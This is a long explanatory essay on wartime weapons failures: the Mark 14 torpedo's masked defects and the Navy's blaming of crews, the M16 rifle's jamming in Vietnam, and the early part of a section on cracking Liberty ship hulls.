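The magnetic exploder often fired too early. It responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. Off Rhode Island, the earth's field points steeply downward, so a ship causes the sharpest horizontal change almost directly beneath its keel. Nearer the equator, where much of the Pacific war took place, the field is flatter and the disturbance spreads out to the sides, so torpedoes could explode 50 feet short of the ship.

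The contact firing pin failed on square hits. It moved along two guide pins at right angles to the torpedo's path. When the torpedo hit a hull head-on, it stopped so abruptly that the guides bent or gripped the firing pin, which then struck the cap too weakly or missed it. Milford found that the same mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but the forces were nearly double at the Mark 14's 46.3 knots. The pin usually worked on glancing hits, which were gentler, so a captain who manoeuvred into the ideal firing position was more likely to get a dud than one who fired from a poor angle.

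### How each defect hid the next

One defect can mask another until somebody repairs the first. A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep often passed under the hull, so its contact pin was never used. It might also pass too far below for the magnetic exploder to respond. Early in 1942 the Bureau made this worse by suggesting that crews set torpedoes to run ten feet below the enemy's keel, so they actually ran about 20 feet below it.

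In August 1942 crews learned of the depth error and began to allow for it. Their torpedoes now ran shallower and entered a ship's magnetic field from the side, and many more exploded early. These early explosions hid the faulty contact pin, because a torpedo that blows up 50 feet short never reaches the hull. The Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic feature in the summer of 1943, which finally made it clear how many torpedoes were hitting hulls without exploding.

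Sometimes two defects cancelled out. A captain might aim at a ship's side, and his torpedo might run too deep and pass under the keel, where its magnetic exploder would set it off and sink the ship. He would reasonably have reported that the torpedo worked.

Masking can also make a good repair look useless. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three faults independently spoiled half the shots. One shot in eight would succeed, and repairing one fault would raise that only to one in four. An official who had expected the repair to solve the problem might well blame the crews for the remaining failures.

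### Why years of testing missed them

The Bureau's own historians, Rowland and Boyd, thought its approach between the wars was not properly scientific and its tests were unrealistic. Their criticism is in the torpedo chapter of *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, which is online as ibiblio's *Torpedoes*.

A torpedo cost about $10,000, so testers wanted it back. They replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated. For years this head weighed about the same as the warhead. Then the Bureau began adding explosive to the warhead, which made it heavier than the exercise head, and the tests no longer showed how a live torpedo would run.

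Newport measured depth with a recorder inside the test head. The recorder also worked from water pressure, and it happened to be at a point where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount as at the tail. The recorder and the depth mechanism therefore agreed even though both were wrong, so their agreement was very weak evidence that the depth reading was correct. Checking the recorder in a tank of still water would not have exposed the fault, because the error appeared only when the torpedo was moving.

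Nets offered an independent check on the depth recorder, because a torpedo leaves a hole at the depth where it passes through. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, and the results contradicted the recorder. But nets sag and drift in a current, so the testers trusted the recorder, which must have seemed more scientific.

In fleet exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either. Cox (2017), director of the Navy's history command, writes in the history *H-008-3* that an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and that the Navy counted a torpedo that passed under the ship as a success without asking how far under it had gone. Because these torpedoes never hit anything, the exercises could not test the contact pin. Newport tested the pin in the late 1930s, found too much friction and fitted a stronger spring, which worked until torpedoes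 became faster.

The Navy tested the magnetic exploder against a real target only in 1926, and accounts of that test conflict. Rowland and Boyd date it to 8 May and write that the first shot sank an old submarine. The U.S. Naval Institute dates it to 26 May and describes two shots at the submarine L-8. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the boat in two. Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes official photographs of both shots, so there were almost certainly two, one of which failed. The exact day is uncertain. Some writers say the Navy never fired a live Mark 14 at a target before the war. This can also be true, because the 1926 torpedoes were older Mark 10s with an experimental exploder.

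One success in two shots is very weak evidence that a device works. If the exploder had failed half the time, two shots would still have included at least one success three times out of four. But the Navy ran no further destructive tests of the exploder before the war, and ran most of its other tests in the same magnetic latitude.

The secrecy meant to protect the exploder from spies also shielded it from criticism. Until the summer of 1941 the fleet had only a dummy version without the magnetic feature, and even after that, few of the people who had to maintain the real one knew much about it. In 1939 Newport reported unexplained early explosions, and the Bureau sent a physicist, who found four causes in about a week. He also reported that Newport's engineers were not using proper tests. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. The physicist's quick results suggest that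 Newport should have invited more outsiders to examine the exploder.

Money limited testing, but some realistic tests did not need an expensive torpedo. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, points out that Newport could have tested the contact exploder by dropping a dummy warhead from a crane. After a year and a half of war, Rear Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau, wrote to Newport that it could and should have done much of the work years earlier, even on a peacetime budget. He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device in future without testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

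### Blaming the crews

The Bureau missed an early warning in 1938, when half the torpedoes fired by destroyers practising off Coronado, California, failed to work properly. Many came up with mud on their heads, so they had evidently hit the bottom, 90 feet down. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling than to the mud.

He may have been right about the maintenance. But it was also a familiar explanation with an easy remedy, and Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they find one of those. Measuring how deep some well-maintained torpedoes ran would have shown whether maintenance was the only problem. Instead, the Bureau continued to trust Newport's procedures for three more years.

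In the first weeks of fighting around Luzon, in the Philippines, submarine crews fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks and sank three ships, according to a documentary cited by Matthews. In late January 1942, after many complaints, the Bureau sent a team under Lieutenant Commander Walker to Pearl Harbor. The team talked to the crews, inspected their torpedoes and concluded that the trouble was poor maintenance and training, made worse by captains who lacked aggression.

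Matthews quotes a submarine staff officer's eyewitness account from Clay Blair's book *Silent Victory*. Walker drilled the men in preparing a torpedo. Near the end he turned its gyroscope backwards, which could send the torpedo on an erratic course, and told the officer to lock it in place. The officer noticed and corrected it. The officer said Walker pointed out no faults in their work but still blamed submarine crews for all the torpedo problems.

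This is one man's recollection, and he plainly disliked Walker's conclusion. But if it is accurate, Walker gave the crew quite a good test by planting an error for them to catch, and he still blamed crews after they caught it.

Newport already had evidence against his conclusion. Milford found that Newport's testers had fired Mark 14s in October 1941 and judged that they ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. Blandy ordered more tests in February and March 1942, which gave the same figure, and the Bureau informed the submarine force generally at the end of April. The Bureau's experts seem to have attributed the whole error to the light test heads. The heads did contribute, but finding this cause may have made the experts less inclined to look for another.

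The submariner Edward Beach recalled that the Navy blamed failed attacks "without exception" on captains, fire-control parties and the men who overhauled torpedoes (quoted in Ohio Center for the Book, *Run Silent Run Deep faulty ordnance*, 2019). He exaggerated, since the Bureau of Ordnance admitted part of the depth error within five months of Pearl Harbor. But the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 008* calls the affair one of the worst attempts at shifting blame in the Navy's history.

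Blaming operators also made the evidence less reliable. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, complaints initially stopped after the Bureau blamed submarine commanders. Tyrrell Jacobs, captain of the *Sargo*, switched off the magnetic feature on his first war patrol after a run of failures, and got into considerable trouble for it. Later, other captains switched it off without permission. Cox writes that some of them exaggerated the size of their targets in reports to justify firing more torpedoes at each one. So the Bureau was judging its exploder partly from attacks in which crews had secretly switched off the magnetic feature.

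In *Damn the torpedoes*, a doctoral dissertation that draws on Perrow, Sims (2017) argues that such denial in Washington was inevitable. This seems too strong, because the same Bureau was able to consult people who might disagree with it. Milford notes that at roughly the same time, and in comparable secrecy, it brought in three outside companies to help develop devices for aiming naval guns.

### Lockwood's fishing net

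Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took over the submarines based in Western Australia in May 1942 and decided to measure the depth error himself. On 20 June, in a bay at Albany, the submarine *Skipjack* fired torpedoes at a large fishing net. The crew had prepared them to weigh the same as live ones. According to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, two torpedoes set for ten feet tore through the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set for zero went through at 11 feet.

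The torpedoes ran 15, 8 and 11 feet too deep, an average of about 11. Three shots are not many, and the results varied, but even the smallest error was twice the four feet the Bureau had admitted. The Bureau objected that Lockwood's torpedoes were badly balanced, a fair point because a nose-heavy torpedo runs deep. Lockwood changed the test heads to meet the objection, fired again and got similar results.

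Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then ordered the Bureau to run its own test. The Bureau found an average error of ten feet and told the fleet on 1 August 1942. By the time of Lockwood's test, American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat.

Crews could correct the error at once by setting their torpedoes ten feet shallower. For a permanent repair, engineers moved the pressure-sensing opening from the tail to the inside of the torpedo's flooded midsection, where the flow of water hardly affected it. They also recalibrated the torpedo for the heavier warhead.

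### Switching off the magnetic exploder

Premature explosions were harder to prove because they looked like hits through a periscope. On the night of 9 April 1943, the submarine *Tunny* got between two lines of Japanese aircraft carriers and fired ten torpedoes from less than 900 yards. The crew heard seven explosions, but all seven torpedoes had gone off early and only lightly damaged one carrier.

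Submariners thought that about ten per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated no more than two per cent from their combat reports. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from Pearl Harbor, also had decoded Japanese radio messages that reported the early explosions. These were better evidence than either estimate because the submarine captains could not have influenced them.

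Lockwood asked Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, for permission to switch off the magnetic feature, and Nimitz agreed. The order almost certainly dates from 24 June 1943, as Cox, Milford and the U.S. Naval Institute all say. Rowland and Boyd give 24 July, but Cox places the submarine *Tinosa*'s attack of that day after the order.

Nimitz's order did not cover the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, where Rear Admiral Ralph Christie was now in command. Christie had helped develop the magnetic exploder and kept it in use. By most accounts he gave it up only in the spring of 1944, although Milford dates this to December 1943. Rowland and Boyd suggest that Christie was dissatisfied with the device but feared that the Navy would drop the idea if his command stopped using it too.

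Because of the disagreement, some boats switched off the magnetic feature while Christie's kept using it. Early explosions stopped in the first group but continued in Christie's. In July 1943, one such explosion showered the submarine *Grouper* with fragments of its own torpedo. The two groups fought in different waters, so this was not a controlled experiment, but there is no obvious reason why one group of crews would suddenly have become much more careful than the other.

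### The *Tinosa* attack

On the morning of 24 July 1943, Lieutenant Commander Lawrence Daspit of the *Tinosa* found Japan's largest tanker, the 19,000-ton *Tonan Maru No. 3*, sailing without an escort. He fired six torpedoes from long range and at a poor angle. Accounts of these opening shots differ, but all report two explosions and that the tanker soon stopped.

With his target now motionless, Daspit moved to within about 875 yards and fired a seventh torpedo at its side. He saw a splash where the torpedo struck, just as his sound operator heard the torpedo's propellers stop, but it did not explode. He fired eight more, one at a time, over the next hour and a half, and his crew took out and checked six of them before firing. None of the eight exploded. The Submarine Force Museum quotes his patrol report on the eleventh torpedo, which hit the tanker, turned right and jumped out of the water.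 "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," he wrote.

This was close to an experiment, because the target was stationary, which removed most of the usual doubt about course and speed, and Daspit could see and hear the torpedoes strike. The crew's checks made poor maintenance less likely. His two explosions had also come from bad positions and none from good ones, the reverse of what poor aim would produce.

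Daspit kept his last torpedo for the base to examine and reached Hawaii on 4 August. Inspectors there found nothing wrong with the torpedo. Within a month, the submarine *Haddock* damaged a tanker with two hits and then fired 11 more torpedoes at it without another explosion. It was harder to blame Daspit's crew once a second crew had the same trouble.

### The cliff and the crane

Lockwood had live torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs on the uninhabited Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe, because inspecting a motionless torpedo could not reveal a fault that appeared only on impact. On 31 August 1943 the first two exploded and the third did not. A diver attached a line to the unexploded warhead, and the team hauled it up and took it apart. The exploder had released the firing pin, but the pin had hit the cap too weakly to set it off.

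Firing at the cliff had shown that the pin could fail, but using live torpedoes to find out how often would have been expensive and dangerous. Lockwood's officers instead filled warheads with concrete, fitted them with exploders and dropped them from a crane onto a steel plate. Seven of the first ten failed. When the officers tilted the plate so that the warheads struck at an angle, the exploder worked every time. This explained why only Daspit's poor shots had exploded.

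Sources disagree about the height of the drop. The online transcription of Rowland and Boyd's chapter gives 900 feet, while *Invention & Technology* and a former submarine force commander, in the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, give 90. Ninety feet is much more plausible, because an object dropped from that height lands at about 45 knots, almost exactly the Mark 14's speed. From 900 feet it would land at over 140 knots, ignoring air resistance, and no ordinary crane is that tall, so the extra zero is probably a mistake.

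In the meantime, crews could aim for glancing hits, which reduced the number of duds. The permanent repair was a lighter firing pin, which pressed less heavily on its guides when the torpedo stopped. On 30 September 1943 the submarine *Barb* left Pearl Harbor with 20 torpedoes fitted with the new pins, and by mid-October all the boats based there had them. The Bureau had meanwhile fired torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay and found the same fault. It preferred a stronger spring, but eventually used both the spring and the lighter pin.

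### The Bureau's case

The Bureau had reasons to doubt the captains, some of them from the fleet itself. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command reported over 600 hits and only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired from Pearl Harbor. Official results also varied widely between captains, some of whom reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same theatre managed less than ten per cent. Rowland and Boyd add that crews made 40 per cent of their attacks at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to judge a target's course or see what a torpedo had done.

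Nine failures in 1,800 shots is 0.5 per cent, but most of those torpedoes missed, and a contact exploder can fail only if the torpedo hits something. Measured against the 600 reported hits, the rate is about 1.5 per cent, still far below seven duds in ten.

The difference probably arose mainly because the magnetic feature was on for most of the period, so the contact pin often had no chance to fail. Captains also recorded torpedoes that struck a hull without exploding as misses, unless someone saw the splash or heard the impact. They might record an early explosion as a hit. The crane test was also harsher than combat, because the warhead had struck squarely in those seven failures.

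The number of hits was also unreliable. Defense Media Network reports that the Navy credited its Pacific submarines with sinking 211 ships in 1942, and that Japanese records examined after the war reduced this to 109. Rowland and Boyd concede that the official reports were inaccurate, though they fairly point out that others had written the reports the Bureau received.

If every captain used the same defective torpedo, the defect alone could not easily explain why one captain did six times as well as another. But this difference could not show that the torpedo was sound, because good captains may still do better than poor ones when a defect lowers everyone's results.

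Some of the spread was probably luck. Suppose that 50 equally skilled captains had each fired ten torpedoes, and that each shot had a one-in-three chance of hitting, roughly the average in the fleet's report. Probably about one captain would have had no hits, and about one would have had seven or more. Rowland and Boyd do not say how many torpedoes the best and worst captains fired, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spread luck explains. The captains also scored their own shots, so an optimist who counted every explosion as a hit would have looked like a better shot than a sceptic.

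Crews did make mistakes. The former submarine force commander writes that torpedoes occasionally ran in circles or failed to run at all, generally because they had been poorly prepared or adjusted. Cox accepts that some of the captains removed for incompetence or timidity deserved it. Neither writer gives the number of cases.

Milford also defends the Bureau on several points. Each defect did obscure the next, the German navy had gone to war with torpedoes that had almost the same faults, and the Bureau responded promptly once somebody had identified the contact problem. He thinks submariners exaggerated their own part in the repairs. Before the end of 1942 the Bureau had recommended a stronger spring for the firing pin, although it was too busy with the other defects to see how serious the duds were. Milford's main criticism is that the Bureau took so long to check the captains' complaints.

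While the torpedoes were defective, the number of ships a captain sank was poor evidence of his ability, and hitting ships squarely could even lower it. The Navy could judge its captains more fairly once the torpedoes worked. A captain who still missed with most of his torpedoes in 1944, when others were sinking the same kinds of targets, had much less excuse.

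## Comparing the approved version with the one issued: the M16 rifle

Unlike the Mark 14 torpedo, which had serious faults from the start, the M16 rifle did well in several early tests, and only later did American soldiers in Vietnam report that it was jamming. An investigator can therefore list everything that changed between the version that passed and the version that failed, then test each change, first separately and then in combination. The list has to cover ammunition, climate, cleaning equipment and training as well as the rifle's parts, because a problem with any of them can stop a rifle from working.

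Eugene Stoner of the ArmaLite company began designing the M16, first named the AR-15, in 1957. In its first Army trial, a year later, it malfunctioned less often than the M14, which the Army had just adopted as its standard rifle. The Army kept the M14 anyway. In 1963 it ordered 85,000 of the new rifles from their manufacturer, Colt, mainly for airborne and special forces, and did not expect to buy more. The war in Vietnam then expanded, and in December 1965 the Army suddenly wanted 100,000 more. According to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), the demand for firepower left too little time for thorough testing.

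The Army's Chief of Staff had appointed this panel in November 1967, after complaints about the rifle reached Congress. Its members reviewed more than 3,500 documents and visited Vietnam. They were officers and officials judging their own service, but were often frank about its mistakes.

### How the rifle reloads itself

When a soldier fires an M16, gas from the burning powder drives the bullet along the barrel. Some of this gas escapes through a small hole partway along the barrel, the gas port, into a tube that leads back to a sliding part, the bolt carrier. The gas pushes the carrier backwards, which unlocks the bolt. The bolt then pulls the empty case out of the chamber (the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge) and throws it clear. The carrier stops against the buffer, which cushions the recoil. A spring then drives the carrier and bolt forward, and the bolt pushes a new cartridge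 from the magazine into the chamber.

The M16 was supposed to fire no more than 850 rounds a minute in automatic fire. If the bolt carrier moves too slowly, it may not travel far enough to eject the spent case or pick up the next cartridge. If it moves too fast, it can bounce as it closes, so the hammer hits too lightly to fire the cartridge.

The speed depends on the powder, because gas from the burning powder supplies the energy. Frankford Arsenal, an Army ammunition centre, compared two batches of cartridges and reported in February 1966 that one powder produced less pressure in the chamber than the other but more at the gas port. That powder therefore pushed the carrier harder and made the rifle fire faster. It also left more fouling. The gas carries solid residue through the tube directly into the working parts, so a dirtier powder fouls the mechanism as well as the barrel.

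### What changed between the tests and Vietnam

The early cartridges contained IMR 4475, a DuPont powder made of small chopped tubes. The Army's specification called for a bullet speed of about 3,250 feet per second and a chamber pressure of no more than 52,000 pounds per square inch. DuPont said it could not meet both requirements. The Army tested other powders between 17 March and 10 April 1964, and in June it approved WC 846, an Olin Mathieson powder with roughly spherical grains that became known as ball powder. The testers did not measure how fast the rifle fired with it, although a Colt representative had told the Army's technical committee on 24 or 25 March, while the tests were under way, that ball powder pushed the rate of fire above the limit.

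Colt had to show that its rifles met this limit before the Army would accept them. The company warned that more than half would fail if it had to test them with both kinds of powder, so the Army let it test with only the DuPont powder. By September 1966 troops in Vietnam had used about 99 million cartridges, 89 million of them loaded with ball powder, which Colt had not used in those tests.

The rifle changed too. In May 1964 Colt asked to revise the drawings for 58 parts, and that summer for 19 more. It later altered the gas tube and the finish on the bolt. Most of these changes were small, but the panel found that the Army had often approved major changes without supporting test data.

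The chamber, which had not changed, was also a problem. It was steel without chrome plating, and it tended to rust in Vietnam's damp climate. Rust pitted the metal, and an empty case could stick in a pitted chamber. The Army had put the M16 through about 250 tests, only two of them in the tropics. An investigator who compared only the drawings of the two versions would have missed this problem, because it came from the change in climate.

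### Stoppages by powder, buffer and chamber

Late in 1965, engineers at Frankford fired 12,000 rounds through each of six rifles, all with the original buffer. Rifles using ball powder fired faster and malfunctioned more often than those using a DuPont powder. The bolt failed to stay open after the last round much more often at rates above 850 rounds a minute. The panel's main report gives the direction of these differences but not the malfunction rate for each powder.

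It does give figures for the buffer, from a large series of small-arms trials in 1965 and 1966. The M16 fired at up to about 960 rounds a minute and had 11.15 stoppages per 1,000 rounds. Colt's automatic rifle, basically the same weapon with a new and heavier buffer, had 3.02. In the part of the trials that concentrated on reliability, the M16 had 20.56 stoppages per 1,000 rounds and the Colt rifle had 1.38.

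These figures are useful but rough. For the trials under harsh conditions, such as mud, engineers had only two M16s. One already failed to eject cases unusually often, but they still used it in four of the nine trials. They also judged the M14 more leniently. It had 4.76 stoppages per 1,000 rounds in the reliability trial, which they attributed to poor quality control because a variant of the M14 had only 0.88. They did not consider the same explanation for the M16, although a nearly identical rifle had performed far better.

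Colt proposed the new buffer for the M16 in January 1966, and it entered production that December. In September 1967 the Army began its most thorough comparison of the old and new buffers, well over a year after choosing the new one.

The U.S. Army panel also followed each kind of malfunction through years of tests. The table shows which way its rate moved after each of three changes.

| Malfunction | Ball powder (1964) | New buffer (1966) | Chrome-plated chamber (1967) |
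|---|---|---|---|
| Empty case sticks in the chamber | Fell sharply | Rose slightly | Fell |
| Next cartridge fails to feed | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Cartridge fails to fire | Rose sharply | Fell sharply | Rose slightly |
| Rifle fails to throw the empty case clear | Rose | Fell | Rose |
| Bolt fails to stay open after the last round | Rose | Fell | Rose slightly |

A stuck case was the most serious of these faults, because a soldier might have to push it out with a cleaning rod under fire. In the Army's tests, stuck cases became less common after the switch to ball powder, presumably because the carrier pulled harder. This is evidence against blaming ball powder for the worst failures. But the panel warned that the figures were not "hard" data, since the tests differed in their conditions and reporting methods. Few of the tests took place in the tropics, so they are weak evidence about what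 happened in a rusty chamber after a week of rain.

### The 1966 survey and the dirty rifles

In October 1966 the Army's headquarters in Vietnam asked for help with the rifle, and a technical team under Lieutenant Colonel Herbert Underwood spent about six weeks there. Its main job was to teach maintenance to a few officers and men from each brigade, who would then teach their own units. The pupils brought their own rifles, magazines, ammunition and cleaning materials to class, according to an account of the visit quoted by the firearms site WeaponsMan. The team could therefore see roughly how soldiers kept their equipment.

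The team blamed the malfunctions mainly on inadequate cleaning, improper lubrication and the continued use of worn parts. It had found too much oil on the rifles, carbon in the chambers and bolts, and grit in the magazines. Some soldiers had put 21 cartridges in a magazine meant for 20, and others were using worn extractors, the hooks that pull out the empty case. But the team had also found officers and sergeants who knew little about the rifle, and shortages of manuals, cleaning equipment and spare parts. Some soldiers may have kept worn extractors because they could not get replacements, which would hardly be their error.

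The team could see that many rifles were dirty. To show that dirt was causing the stoppages, it also needed to know how often clean rifles jammed. If four in five rifles were dirty, about four in five of the jammed rifles would be dirty even if dirt made no difference. The panel's summary of the survey doesn't compare how often clean and dirty rifles jammed.

Some soldiers resented how experts treated them. A passage on the book site Babelio, from a book about the M16, describes an ordnance team that had already decided a battalion was not cleaning its rifles, "without so much as a question to us". The speaker may have been unfair to the team. Culver (2022), another veteran of the rifle's early problems, admits in *The Saga of the M16 in Vietnam (part 1)* that his bitterness will probably colour his story. Durham (2021), an Army major who studied the affair, writes in *The M-16* that memoirs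 are valuable for how the rifle performed in combat but often confuse the reasons for its failures.

Underwood's team did not blame only the soldiers. In one passage the panel credits the team with recommending a chrome-plated chamber, but elsewhere it attributes that recommendation to a team that visited in the spring of 1967.

### Did poor cleaning cause stoppages?

Poor maintenance almost certainly caused some stoppages. The 1st Air Cavalry Division told Underwood's team that it was having no trouble with the rifle and asked for instruction only for its repair shop. If that was accurate, a unit that maintained its M16s well could keep them working even before the new buffer and the plated chamber arrived. In August and September 1967, a Defense Department team questioned 1,585 men who carried M16s. It concluded that the main direct cause of stoppages was stuck cartridge cases, which resulted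 from dirty or corroded cartridges and badly maintained chambers.

Soldiers were still making mistakes early in 1968, when the panel questioned more than 2,000 of them. About 23 per cent were oiling their ammunition, against instructions. The soldiers cleaned their rifles almost every day but their magazines and ammunition only about once a week, which suggests that many did not know how important it was to keep these clean.

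The Army had given soldiers little training on the M16. According to the U.S. Army's *Review and Analysis of M16 Rifle Training* (1968), an appendix to the panel's report, the American commander in Vietnam asked for 170,000 rifles on 6 December 1965. The Army's training schools and centres then had 604. A few days later, Army headquarters in the Pacific described the M16 as a simple weapon that "poses no training or maintenance problems", though it still recommended four days of training. The minimum for infantrymen going to Vietnam became eight hours, and many men missed even that. One brigade received its M16s ten days before it left.

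Soldiers were also short of cleaning equipment. By June 1963 the rifle's designer and an Air Force marksmanship unit had both concluded that the rifle needed a special brush to clean the chamber. The Army did not award a contract for one until May 1966, and in February 1968 some riflemen in Vietnam still had none, although the depots there had enough. In 1964 Colt suggested adding a compartment to the rifle for cleaning equipment, but it was still not in production four years later.

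Ball powder left more fouling for soldiers to remove, and the bare steel chamber rusted. Regular cleaning could slow the rust but not repair a chamber that was already pitted. Inspectors found that about 65 per cent of the Marines' M16s were unserviceable because of pitted chambers.

The people who chose the powder, left the chamber unchromed and delayed the chamber brush had created latent conditions that made cleaning more necessary and harder. Another soldier with eight hours' training and no chamber brush would probably not have kept his rifle any cleaner. Commanders in Vietnam were also partly responsible, since some of the brushes were sitting in their depots.

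### The Ichord subcommittee and the Army's reply

A House subcommittee led by Richard Ichord began investigating the M16 in May 1967 and went to Vietnam in June. At least half the men it interviewed had experienced serious malfunctions, mostly stuck cartridge cases, and about half would have preferred the M14. The investigators could not link the malfunctions to any particular lubricant or make of ammunition.

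The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* appeared in October 1967. Ichord and the two other members accepted that proper care was of the utmost importance, and blamed commanders for failing to supervise cleaning or distribute equipment. But they found that ball powder was the major contributor to the malfunctions, and that officials' failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". Durham says the negligence finding also covered Colt, but the text the panel reprinted names only Army officials.

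The U.S. Army panel answered the findings one by one. It agreed that Army officials had known since March 1964 that ball powder raised the rate of fire, had knowingly accepted rifles that would have failed with ball powder, and had delayed repairs. It rejected the charge of near-criminal negligence because it had found no evidence of wilful negligence. This is a weak reply, because people can be negligent without meaning to be.

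The panel thought the subcommittee was right about ball powder's effect on the total number of malfunctions but wrong about its effect on the most serious kind, stuck cases. It attributed those to poor cleaning, worn extractors and their springs, and corroded chambers. The Army's test results support the panel, though they were not good enough to rule out some effect from the powder. The panel was less convincing about how the Army had chosen the powder. It disagreed with the finding that test data did not support the change, then admitted in the same reply that the Army's justification "was not based on test data".

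In an article for Small Arms Review, Christopher Bartocci also thinks that fouling alone does not explain the early failures. He holds the Army's Ordnance Corps responsible.

### Testing the changes together

The subcommittee had asked for an independent test of the modified rifle with both kinds of powder. A Defense Department evaluation group ran one in Panama in January 1968. By then the Army was also using a newer DuPont powder, IMR 8208M, and this time the DuPont powder contributed to the malfunctions. The department suspended the use of IMR 8208M in ordinary cartridges, leaving ball powder as the approved choice.

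The rifle had changed since the Frankford tests, which may be why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Engineers had made the buffer heavier to slow the bolt carrier, which ball powder was driving too fast. The DuPont powder supplied less energy, sometimes too little for a rifle with the heavier buffer. The panel gave this as the reason the bolt more often failed to stay open in Panama. With ball powder, carbon around the firing pin caused more failures to fire in the new rifles.

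Suppose a rifle with the old buffer jams three times per 1,000 rounds with DuPont powder and 11 times with ball powder. With the new buffer, it jams nine times with DuPont powder and three times with ball powder. An engineer who tests both powders with the old buffer will blame ball powder, and one who tests them with the new buffer will blame DuPont's. Both have measured correctly, but the extra jams come from pairing a powder with the wrong buffer.

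To find such a mismatch, testers need to try the parts and powders in combination. Two powders, two buffers and two chambers make eight combinations, or 16 tests if each is tried both clean and dirty. Each test needs several rifles and many rounds, because a faulty combination can pass by chance. If stoppages occur at random, a rifle that averages three per 1,000 rounds has about a 1 in 20 chance of firing 1,000 rounds without one. Testing every combination takes more time and ammunition than an army at war will want to spare, but testers can save some of both by starting with pairs that affect the same part of the cycle, such as powder and buffer.

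Without those tests, it is hard to tell which change had which effect. The panel blames the chrome chamber in one passage for the increase in bolts that failed to stay open, and in another blames the DuPont powder that testers used in Panama. The Defense Department's team credited better training and discipline for the improvement in Vietnam during 1967, but the Army was also fitting new buffers during the same months.

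Tests of the M16 showed that ball powder raised the rate of fire in rifles with the original buffer, and that the heavier buffer lowered it. The tests cannot establish what share of the jams in Vietnam came from dirt, because nobody compared clean and dirty rifles there while keeping everything else the same.

Comparing versions can also miss a fault that both share. By 1968, more than half of the M16's remaining malfunctions were failures to feed. The panel blamed these mainly on the standard magazine and recommended a study of the magazines.

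## Separating poor workmanship from poor steel and design: the Liberty ships

At about eleven at night on 16 January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon. The air was just below freezing and the water was calm. People a mile away heard the hull break. The crack ran across the deck, down both sides and through the bottom girders. According to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding institute TWI, only the bottom plating held.

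The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *SS Schenectady* records that Henry Kaiser's shipyard had completed the tanker on 31 December, two and a half months ahead of schedule. The ship was a T2 tanker, not a Liberty ship, the plain cargo vessel that American yards built in the thousands, but both types had welded hulls and came from the same wartime programme. *Time* reported that nobody knew what had caused the break and that the FBI was among those investigating.

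Welding was the obvious suspect when Liberty ships' hulls cracked. The Liberty was based on an old British steamer with a riveted hull, and the Truman Committee's *Merchant Shipping* (1944), a Senate report on the wartime yards, described welding as the biggest change in how they built the ship. The yards also had new workers making new kinds of joint, the hull was now in effect one continuous piece of metal, and the steel was a kind developed for riveted ships. A crack at a weld could have come from poor work by the welder, a good weld in a bad place, or steel too brittle to tolerate a small flaw.

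### The Baltimore welders

Investigators had good reasons to suspect the welders. American shipbuilding had been fairly inactive since the First World War, and few people understood both welding and ships. The Truman Committee found that yards hired shipfitters who knew little about welding, or welders who knew almost nothing about ships, and had to set up large training programmes.

In April 1943 the FBI arrested seven former welders from the Bethlehem yards on charges of sabotaging Liberty ships. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, said the men had admitted making faulty welds to finish quickly and earn more money, and that there was no evidence that an enemy had directed them. The Evening Star, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Defective Welding* (1943) that many of the welds were in vital parts of the ships and that only X-rays could reveal the faults.

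The economist Peter Thompson describes the method in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997). Welders put unmelted electrodes or slugs of iron in the groove between two plates, then covered them with a thin layer of weld. This was much faster than filling the groove properly, but it seriously weakened the joint. Thompson counts nine accused welders in Baltimore, two more than the newspaper. A court convicted one of them, a minor, and imposed a sentence of 18 months in a reformatory. At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, some unskilled welders had skilled friends or relatives take their qualifying tests.

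These acts were deliberate, so "operator error" is, if anything, too mild a term. But managers had made cheating profitable by paying bonuses for speed, and weak inspection kept the risk of getting caught fairly low. The Truman Committee found that inspectors were badly paid and that their superiors did not always support them.

Ships from the Baltimore yard nevertheless cracked less often than most. In the committee's figures from the spring of 1944, about 10 per cent of them had fractures, against 21 per cent across all the yards it compared and 43 per cent at Calship. *Revisiting (Some of) the Lasting Impacts of the Liberty Ships*, by Harris, Grogg and colleagues, gives one likely reason: the Baltimore yard was the only one that riveted all the lengthwise seams in the outer hull, and a riveted seam can stop a crack. The committee cautioned that some yards had sent more ships into cold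 seas than others. Even so, dishonest welding does not seem to explain why some yards' ships cracked more often than others'.

### How steel turns brittle

Steel usually stretches before it breaks, and the stretching absorbs energy that would otherwise drive a crack forward. In a brittle fracture, the steel snaps with almost no stretching, so a crack can cross a ship almost instantly. The steel in these ships became brittle when cold, at a temperature that differed from plate to plate.

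A notch makes brittle fracture more likely. Engineers use the word for any abrupt interruption in a structure, such as the square corner of a hatch, the sudden end of a stiffening bar, or a gap inside a weld. Stress that would spread evenly through a plain plate concentrates around the notch.

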